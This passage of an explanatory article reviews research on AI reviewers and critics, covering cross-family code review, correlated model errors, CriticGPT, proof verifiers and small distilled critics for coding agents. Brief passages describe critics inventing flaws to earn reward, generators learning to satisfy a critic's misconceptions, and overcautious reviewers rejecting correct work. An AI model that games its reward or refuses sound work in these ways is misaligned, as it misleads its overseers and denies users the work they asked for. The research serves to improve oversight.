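| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer of both sets of programs, as one would expect if capability matters most. Averaged over the two writers, 100 programs passed after review by the other model and 102 after self-review, so using a different model as the reviewer brought no visible benefit by itself. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 of its working ones. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's failing programs and broke 13 of Claude's working ones, in one case by replacing a working method for finding medians with one that failed.

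The set-up favours the stronger model because the reviewer submits the final program, so it can ignore the draft and solve the problem itself. If a reviewer only writes a critique, the generator can still reject bad advice. Xiang and colleagues also gave the reviewer no separate step for deciding whether to intervene, and they suspect this encouraged needless rewrites.

A developer who can afford the stronger model as a reviewer should consider using it as the generator instead. Claude alone solved 91.4% of the problems at about 23 cents each, while GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer solved 89.7% at about 44 cents each. A strong reviewer makes more sense when it reads much less than the generator writes, as it can in a long agent session.

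Rubber Duck, a feature GitHub introduced in April 2026 for its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, asks a model from another family to criticise the agent's plans and code. On a benchmark of difficult software problems, adding GPT-5.4 as a reviewer for Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub credits the reviewer's different training, but it compared the pair with Sonnet working without a reviewer, so GPT-5.4's own strength, or any second review, could have produced the same gain. GitHub (2026) has since added a Claude reviewer for sessions run by GPT models.

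*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for choosing a reviewer from another family, with tests of 37 open models on nine benchmarks. The reviewers gave only verdicts, and the researchers calculated how much accuracy would rise if a generator kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. That makes 82% of the accepted answers right, a gain of 22 points. If the reviewer accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain shrinks to 6 points.

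Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family than the generator, smaller when both came from the same family, and smallest when a model reviewed its own answers. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Capability may explain part of the difference in gains, because the generators a strong model reviews from other families are on average weaker than it is and leave more errors to filter out. All reviewers helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

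Lu and colleagues also suggest that strong reasoning models gain so little from self-review because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The same explanation could apply to Claude and GPT-5.5. Claude spent more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on its first drafts and gained nothing from reviewing them, while GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points.

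### Reviewers that reject correct answers

A reviewer that finds many errors can still be a poor choice if it also objects to good work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared reviewers while keeping the generator fixed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions: Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, and after a rejection Gemini read the critique and revised once.

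| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final number correct | 58 | 64 | 52 |

Self-review detected the most errors (85%), but the model was too harsh on its own work and also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for gpt-oss-20b. The self-reviews came from a separate call that saw the problem and the end of the solution, so this was close to a fresh session.

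Gemini mistakenly rejected 18 of its own correct answers. It then returned the same answer in 15 cases and switched to a wrong one in the other three. A generator that followed every critique could have gotten all 18 wrong, which would have left it with 43 correct answers, fewer than with no review.

Only the 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b over no review was significant. The difference between 58 and 64 correct answers was not (p = 0.238), so the evidence about which answers the reviewers rejected is stronger. Even that comparison somewhat favors gpt-oss-20b, because a rate limit cut off 16% of its reviews and Tanveer counted these as acceptances. This hides any mistaken rejections it would have made, as well as any errors it would have caught. The experiment also covers only one generator and one outside reviewer of useful strength, so it cannot separate the effect of model family from that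 of capability.

As a reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B changed no final answers, yet the pipeline used twice as many tokens as the generator alone. Some of its approvals fluently restated wrong solutions. These results are a reason for caution about choosing a reviewer for its low price. A shorter prompt had changed its behaviour before the main run, so a different prompt might make it intervene more often, though not necessarily more usefully.

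### Mistakes that models share

The case for using a second model as the reviewer depends on it making different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, where both models give the true answer and are marked wrong.

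Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel et al. (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, this method overrated weaker models because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the key. The overrating was worse for models from the same provider as the grader.

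How much a shared weakness costs depends on the reviewer's own error rate as well as the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, 9.8% are accepted by both. Using a reviewer from another family that lowers ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Using a reviewer that accepts only 10% of false claims, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate reviewer helps more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

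Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models judged fixed statements, and errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's writing.

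Adding more reviewers has the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and used the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. On one dataset, a majority vote scored 77.7%, while the best single judge scored 84.2%. On another, when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Agreement between a generator and a reviewer is therefore limited evidence that the work is correct, even when they come from different companies.

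Pooling critiques keeps a bug that only one of three reviewers notices, which a majority vote would discard. Song's mixed pair could therefore find more errors even though its members' findings overlapped heavily. Pooling also produces a longer list to check, since around 70% of the findings from both Claude and GPT-5.4 matched no planted error. The benefit shrinks quickly as reviewers are added. When Song added Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer, the share of planted errors found rose from 56.7% to 58.0%, or two more errors out of 150.

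## Training a critic on errors that people plant and mark

The reviewers in the previous comparisons were general-purpose models that followed a prompt. A developer who wants a better critic can train one, but someone then has to judge its critiques. Judging is hardest on the tasks where a critic would help most, because a person who can't find the bug in a program also can't tell whether the critic missed it. To reduce this problem, people can plant an error and describe it, so that they know at least one thing a good critique should mention. OpenAI researchers used planted errors to test a critic in 2022 and to train one in 2024. In both projects, people supplied the supervision and read the finished critiques.

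### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They collected more than 6,000 questions and summaries for more than 2,000 stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles. People first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. People then read the model's summaries, marked whether each had a flaw, described the flaw and wrote a better version. Once the model could write critiques, people marked which were valid and helpful. The researchers fine-tuned one model on all these tasks together, so the critic had the same knowledge as the model whose summaries it read.

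The researchers tested whether the critiques helped by asking readers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some readers also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. These readers found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for readers without help, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

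Readers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, and a longer list of criticisms isn't necessarily a better one. To check the lists, people who had written deliberately misleading summaries and recorded what was wrong with them looked for those planted flaws in other readers' criticisms. This check produced the rise from 27% to 45% reported earlier. The same writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, against 73% for unassisted readers, so the additional criticisms were about as sound as the rest. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions.

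### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models recognised flaws with how well they described them. They had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between the answers in two ways. To measure recognition, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure explanation, they had the model critique each answer and a person judge how serious each criticism was, then kept the answer with the less serious flaw. When the chosen answer is compared with one of the original pair, a random choice wins half the time. A perfect choice wins 75% of the time, because half the comparisons are between identical answers and count as ties.

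Choosing answers by the model's ratings gave better results than choosing them by its critiques on summaries and satisfiability problems, but worse results on six-digit addition and reading questions.

A gap between recognising a flaw and explaining it matters for oversight because a supervisor who can't check the work can't check an unexplained verdict either. With a critique that identifies a passage and explains what is wrong with it, the supervisor has a specific claim to check. OpenAI considered this gap particularly important for supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information. If the assistant can tell that an answer is bad but can't explain why, people may never learn what the problem was.

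Some of the measured gap may not come from unspoken knowledge of flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could predict a flaw without finding one, by recognising the style of a writer whose summaries were often criticised. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. Among the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still described the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's verdicts are therefore a poor guide to the upper limit of what a critic could find.

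### Planting bugs in code

CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues built, is a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews short programs written by ChatGPT. They trained it as follows:

1. A contractor edits a program to introduce a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, `[[] for _ in range(n)]` creates a list of *n* empty lists. The contractor replaces it with `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but repeats a single list *n* times, so that adding an item to one adds it to all of them.
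2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered program and tries to make sure that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
3. The contractor compares four critiques of the program: three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. A form asks, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each critique mentions the planted bug, misses another serious problem, contains a trivial complaint or contains an invented problem. It also asks how concise the critique is and how good it is overall.
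4. The researchers train a reward model, which reads a critique and predicts its overall ranking as a number.
5. Reinforcement learning then makes the critic more likely to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The reward therefore depends on how contractors would rate a critique, whether or not a generator could use it to write a better program.

McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained only on comparisons of critiques for unaltered programs did far worse on both planted and natural bugs than critics whose training included planted bugs. Contractors disagreed more often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to, and the researchers suspect that this noise produced a worse reward model. By a rough extrapolation, a ChatGPT model without critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few planted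 bugs as the critic trained on them.

### Trading length against precision

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial or imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They added a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets a developer choose how long the critiques are without retraining the critic.

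Every comment in a critique starts by quoting part of the program. The search makes the critic open a quotation, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four versions. The reward model selects the best two. The search then makes both of these continue with another quotation, samples four continuations of each, and repeats this until it has completed four rounds. That gives 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, and the search returns the one with the highest total:

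total = reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.5, and one with five comments has a score of 0.9. A length modifier of 0.1 per comment makes the totals 1.7 and 1.4, so the search returns the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so it returns the long one. In most tests, the researchers used a setting that produced four comments on average. They didn't know which setting would be best for supervising ChatGPT's training, since finding out would have meant repeating the data collection at each one.

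Running a reviewer several times creates the same trade-off. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model review programs that had passed their visible tests, and used hidden tests to determine which were faulty. One review flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. When Dong ran eight reviews and counted a program as flagged if any of them objected, the share rose to 30.0%, but 16.0% of the correct programs were flagged too. Adding a sentence to the instructions that told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of faulty programs flagged in a single review from 10 to 25 out of 56. Flags on correct programs rose by an estimated 12.5 percentage points, though the uncertainty range included no change.

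### How CriticGPT compared with people

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on planted bugs that they had kept out of training and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had caught. Human reviewers wrote critiques of the same programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. Other contractors then rated the critiques side by side on the same form as in training. They saw a description of the known bug but not who had written each critique.

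On natural bugs, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 62.8% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. On planted bugs, they preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The paper gives the rates of caught and invented bugs only in charts, but the order is clear. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers. They also made many more trivial complaints and invented more bugs, though CriticGPT did both less than ChatGPT. The human reviews were shorter, and some reviewers didn't know the libraries the programs used. More expert or more patient reviewers would probably have narrowed the difference.

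The researchers also gave some reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a starting point. These reviewers contributed mainly by deleting comments and seldom added any. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own. The teams did, however, balance comprehensiveness against false claims better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, take this as a case where a team failed to exceed the AI's performance, which is right for overall preference and comprehensiveness but not for that balance.

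CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique judged in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated the answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% figure includes only answers the critic had flagged, and because a persuasive critique can lower a rating unfairly.

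In the most direct test of supervision, critiques did not significantly improve contractors' accuracy. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem and had 20 minutes to identify the one that passed its tests, without running any code. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to problems this hard, whereas the critic had only one attempt at each critique, and they suspect that this imbalance explains the result. The experiment still shows that raters can like a critic's reviews in one setting and get little help from it in another.

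### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted bugs differ from the natural errors a generator makes. In the CriticGPT data, the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch. Reinforcement learning also taught the critic to leave out types of error that contractors rarely planted. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than ChatGPT, although ChatGPT had received more training overall. The natural bugs are also a biased sample because people had already caught all of them, so testing on them doesn't measure how well the critic finds errors that people miss.

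*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs. Twelve models reviewed two versions of each of 42 designs, one containing a language model's mistake and one in which a program had changed a single operation. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. A swapped operator is easy to notice, whereas the real mistakes were in code that a model had written to look right. The contractors who worked on CriticGPT planted much subtler bugs because they were trying to fool a critic, so the size of this difference doesn't apply to their bugs. The comparison does show that a critic's score on automatically planted errors can overstate how well it finds real ones.

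*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a much larger drop, with the best model's F1 falling from 0.847 on synthetic code samples to 0.066 on real proposed changes. This drop is harder to interpret because the real changes were about 20 times as long and often involved several files. CriticGPT's tests also used short programs, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines.

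False alarms were the larger problem in Mahmud's main test, which used 114 designs. The twelve models rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. They misapplied rules of the hardware language or invented requirements that weren't in the specification. For three of the weaker models, asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, but asking them to trace the logic after they had given a verdict did not help.

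### False criticism that persuades people

A bug that the critic invents does more harm if the reader believes it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced CriticGPT, acknowledged that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented bug. Because the main model would be trained on those labels, consistent mistakes could teach it to satisfy the critic's misconceptions. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but they didn't test this because training models with and without the critic was too expensive.

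Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how different kinds of help from an AI assistant affected people's judgement of whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and the researchers varied which of these the raters saw. They concentrated on 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

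Raters judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly without help and 73.3% with the search results and quoted evidence. This help raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was 86% where the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

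Evidence helped the raters only slightly, and the benefit disappeared in a later round, when they had more practice. By then, seeing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Fact-checking differs from code review, but the results suggest that a critic for human readers should show them a failing input or a quoted line and say little about its own conclusion. Readers can check the input themselves, while an explanation can sound convincing even when the bug doesn't exist.

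### From CriticGPT to a code reviewer in daily use

CriticGPT read a question and a short answer, and could not open other files or run the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later built for its coding agent, Codex, which can search the whole code repository and execute code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when the team gave it these abilities, whereas CriticGPT's length setting could only improve one of these measures by worsening the other. Training the model for code review improved the results further.

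The team gave precision priority over recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted comments with a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a developer 30 minutes, every comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct saves an average of 18 − 5 − 4 = 9 minutes. At 20%, the average is 6 − 5 − 8 = −7 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. With these numbers, a comment is worth making only if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being correct. That threshold would be much lower for a warning about a security flaw that could cause days of work.

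The best balance also depends on whether the feedback goes to a person or to a model in training. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automated checks that grade code during training, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there and no developer has to read each alarm. They warn against using one model both to grade code in training and to give feedback to developers. A generator trained with an over-sensitive checker could become overly cautious, and a human reader would lose patience with the false alarms.

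By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day. On OpenAI's own code changes, authors responded to its comments by changing the code in 52.7% of cases. This is evidence that developers found many comments worth acting on, but it does not measure precision, since an author may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. It also does not measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The team considers over-reliance a serious risk, because developers may start treating a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

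### Critics for mathematical proofs

Proofs pose a similar problem to code without tests. A wrong step can be hard to find, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts give model-written proofs a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a critic to list a proof's problems and predict its score. Apart from a check on the format, the reward was:

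reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A critic could still receive the full reward for inventing an error. If experts gave a proof 0 because of a false lemma, for example, the critic could predict 0 and object to a correct equation instead. The researchers therefore had experts grade the critiques as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their grades. They multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a critic that invented an error would now get nothing. The average grade the meta-verifier gave to critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted proof scores as accurately as before. Because the meta-verifier was used for both the reward and the final measurement, some of the increase could reflect critiques fitted to that model's grading.

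Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found that newer models also give right verdicts more often than right reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, rejected 73.3% of invalid university-level proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'. Across eleven model settings, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points. This gap is similar to the one Saunders and colleagues described, except that some of these verdicts may have been lucky guesses.

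Kong and colleagues also trained their own critic, using about 2,000 expert annotations that separated fatal errors from ones that were easy to repair. They tested each change to the training on 94 proofs that they had set aside:

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and the explanation | 66.1% | 72.1% |
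| With more annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With about 1,200 repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight reviews all accept it | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the explanation improved the detection of errors, even when the test counted only the verdict. The next two rows show that adding mostly flawed proofs made the critic reject more of everything, including valid work. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions and adding the repaired versions as valid examples. The test set is small, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the change from 56.8% to 81.4% is large. A developer who plants bugs in programs already has the original versions and can use them as valid examples, provided they are correct.

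Strong models without this training can also be too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated conventional omissions or harmless notation as errors. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), an agent for open mathematical problems, the critic helped block wrong solutions on almost every problem. But it rejected every version of one solution that human referees considered correct apart from minor revisions, and on another problem it accepted an incorrect proof that relied on an unsupported technical claim.

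Some apparent false alarms are mistakes in the human labels. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that annotators had marked correct but models had rejected, and found that most rejections by GPT-5 mini or stronger models identified a real, critical error. Dong also found that a reviewer had flagged real defects in reports and datasets that were supposed to be clean. Developers who train a critic on labels like these penalise it for flagging real errors that the annotators missed.

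In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human annotation of new proofs entirely with an automated procedure. They ran the critic many times on each proof and used repeated meta-verification to check the problems it reported. If this check upheld enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received full marks. In spot checks, the resulting labels agreed well with expert judgement.

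## Training a small critic on a stronger model's critiques

Paying people to plant errors and grade critiques is slow and expensive. A developer can instead collect feedback that people have already written, or have a stronger model write it.

*Shepherd* (2023) trained a small critic mostly on existing feedback. It took discussions from Stack Exchange and 16 Reddit forums, and treated each post as a question, a comment as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique. It kept a reply that called the answer wrong only if the reply had a higher vote score than the answer. It also used 1,317 critiques from paid reviewers, at $8 each. In human ratings, the critic made very helpful suggestions more often than ChatGPT, but it also more often misjudged whether an answer was right. The paper evaluated only the critiques, and didn't test whether a model could use them to write better answers.

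Distillation trains a small model to reproduce the output of a stronger teacher model. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon distilled the critiques of Claude Opus 4.6 into models with four and eight billion parameters, which then guided larger coding agents whose weights stayed fixed.

### What the teacher writes

Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the task, the agent's trajectory and its own earlier feedback. It comments on actions that have already run. If the trajectory is too long, a program cuts the middle and keeps the task and the latest steps. The critic then fills in a fixed format:

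1. It checks for twelve kinds of error. Some concern the specification, such as repeating finished steps. Others concern reasoning, such as misunderstanding the problem or choosing the wrong tool, or coordination, such as losing sight of the goal or not checking the work. For each error it finds, it gives one sentence of evidence and one on how to recover.
2. It states whether the agent is on track, needs correction or needs critical intervention. The last is only for a source file that an edit has broken, or an action that the agent has repeated at least three times.
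3. It gives one or two sentences of overall guidance.
4. After step 100 of the 150 that the agent is allowed, it also takes the remaining budget into account and favours submitting, because the agent loses any work it hasn't submitted.

The instructions forbid the critic to write commands, propose code changes or say where in the code to look. They also make "on track" the default, because needless criticism can lead an agent to reconsider sound decisions and repeat steps without making progress.

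In one task from Django, a web framework, the agent used a text-editing command to add a method to a file, and each attempt inserted duplicates. The trained critic pointed out the repetition and the poor choice of tool, and recommended rewriting the file another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

### What imitation fixed

Gandhi and colleagues ran two open models as agents on 500 programming tasks and had Opus write a critique every five steps. They then trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on these critiques with supervised fine-tuning. They removed malformed critiques but kept those from failed attempts, reasoning that success depends more on the agent than on the critic.

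Before training, the 8B model followed the format in 43.4% of its outputs, and 19.3% contained invented shell commands. Of the 354 errors it reported, 330 were failures to verify the work, and its usual advice was to run the test script. After training, it followed the format 85.8% of the time and no longer invented commands.

The fine-tuned critic also largely agreed with Opus about which errors an agent had made (F1 of 0.74 overall, and 0.91 for repeated steps). It was much worse at advising the agent what to do. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the guidance in a sample of 132 critiques and rated 67% of the teacher's guidance both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. Another 53% of the small critic's guidance pointed in the right direction but was too vague, and 18% was wrong. Imitation may have taught the critic to identify errors better than to give advice because a repeated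 command is visible in the trajectory, while good advice on the next step often requires understanding the bug.

Imitation also had limits in *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026), which trained a 30-billion-parameter model to judge whether a coding agent had succeeded. GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and explained what made the difference. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these analyses raised the model's accuracy from 57% to 66%, the same as always answering "success", because about 66% of the test attempts were successful. However, the fine-tuned model caught 62% of the failures, up from almost none before training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the test results then raised accuracy to 78%. Hu and Chong measured only the verdicts, so the explanations may not have improved as much.

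### Choosing between ten critiques

Gandhi and colleagues used preference training to make the 4B critic's guidance more correct and specific. At each review point, the fine-tuned critic wrote ten critiques, and Opus picked the best and the worst. The researchers kept a pair only if the best critique was both correct and clear and the worst failed on at least one count. Direct preference optimisation then increases this margin:

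margin = log(new probability of better ÷ old probability of better) − log(new probability of worse ÷ old probability of worse)

If training doubles the probability of the better critique and halves that of the worse one, the margin is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. Both critiques are on-policy, so the small critic can already write the better one. This is an advantage over imitating Opus, whose critiques may depend on knowledge that a small model lacks.

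With this second stage, the agents solved 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points more tasks than with the 4B critic trained only by imitation. The researchers didn't repeat the check that produced the 29% figure, so we don't know how much of the gap in guidance the second stage closed. Neither stage used the agent's success or failure as a training signal.

### Results with six coding agents

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and its patch has to pass hidden tests. The table shows the percentage of issues each agent resolved.

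| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | 4B, imitation | 4B, imitation and preferences | 8B, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

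The best of the trained critics for each agent added 5.6 to 16.0 points, and all six gains are statistically significant (p < 0.001). Using the 4B critic with both stages of training for every agent would have added 5.6 to 14.4 points.

The untrained critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score in one case, from 20.4% to 16.8%. With this critic, the agent always submitted a patch and repeated itself less, but the share of patches that edited a relevant file fell from 57.4% to 46.6%. Someone who monitored only loops and unfinished runs would have thought the critic was helping. With the fully trained 4B critic, 75.8% of patches edited a relevant file.

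For some agents, much of the gain came from submitting a patch in more runs. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted one in 36.0% of its runs without a critic and in 83.4% with the 8B critic. The share of submitted patches that were correct fell from 60% to 45%, probably because the additional submissions were for harder tasks. Even the untrained critic produced about half of GLM's gain.

Simple reminders might achieve some of this without a critic. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed messages that a program sends when an agent loops, stalls or skips a stage of the work. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, these messages alone raised the success rates of three agents by 1.7 to 5.8 points. GPT-OSS-120B already submitted a patch in 95.2% of its runs without a critic, so reminders to finish can't explain the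 gain for that model.

Gandhi and colleagues ran each critic at intervals of five and ten steps and reported the better result. They chose between the intervals using the test tasks, which slightly favours the critics over the agents working alone. The bias in the headline gains is probably small, because all six come from the five-step interval.

A larger concern is that the training tasks came from the same software projects as the test tasks, though from different issues. The critic may have learned things about these projects that wouldn't help elsewhere. On 300 tasks in other programming languages, the 8B critic raised two agents' scores by six tasks (2.0 points) each.

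The small critics were cheap to run. Adding the 8B critic to Qwen3-Next-80B lowered the total cost per task from $0.08 to $0.03, because the agent needed fewer steps. The two Qwen agents gained about 18 points each with Opus as the critic, at $0.17 and $0.27 per task, and about 5 points with the 8B critic, at $0.03 to $0.04. The 8B critic thus provided a little over a quarter of the teacher's benefit for less than a fifth of the total cost, excluding training.

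All six agents scored far below the best models. The highest score in the table is 37.6%, whereas the top score on the same benchmark had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Stronger agents probably make fewer of the mistakes that a small critic can spot, such as repeating a failed command.

Stronger agents can still benefit from a strong critic. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to criticise an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B. The agent's success rate rose from 75.3% to 79.3% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, but that gain is about as large as the variation between runs. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the success rate rose from 32.4% to 41.3%. I expect a 4B critic would help an agent at this level much less, but neither experiment tested that.

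### General direction or a concrete fix

The teacher, Opus, helped less when Gandhi and colleagues barred it from writing commands and code. Qwen3-32B resolved 26.8% of the issues when Opus gave only general advice, and 40.6% without this restriction. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rates were 38.2% and 48.0%.

The researchers then looked for solution copying in a sample of 50 tasks. More than 30% of the lines in the submitted patch came from the critic in 23 cases with detailed advice and in one case with general advice. The agent resolved 32 of the 50 tasks with detailed advice and 22 with general advice, and the researchers attribute the difference to copying. In one Django task, Opus wrote the corrected function, and the agent copied it and passed the tests.

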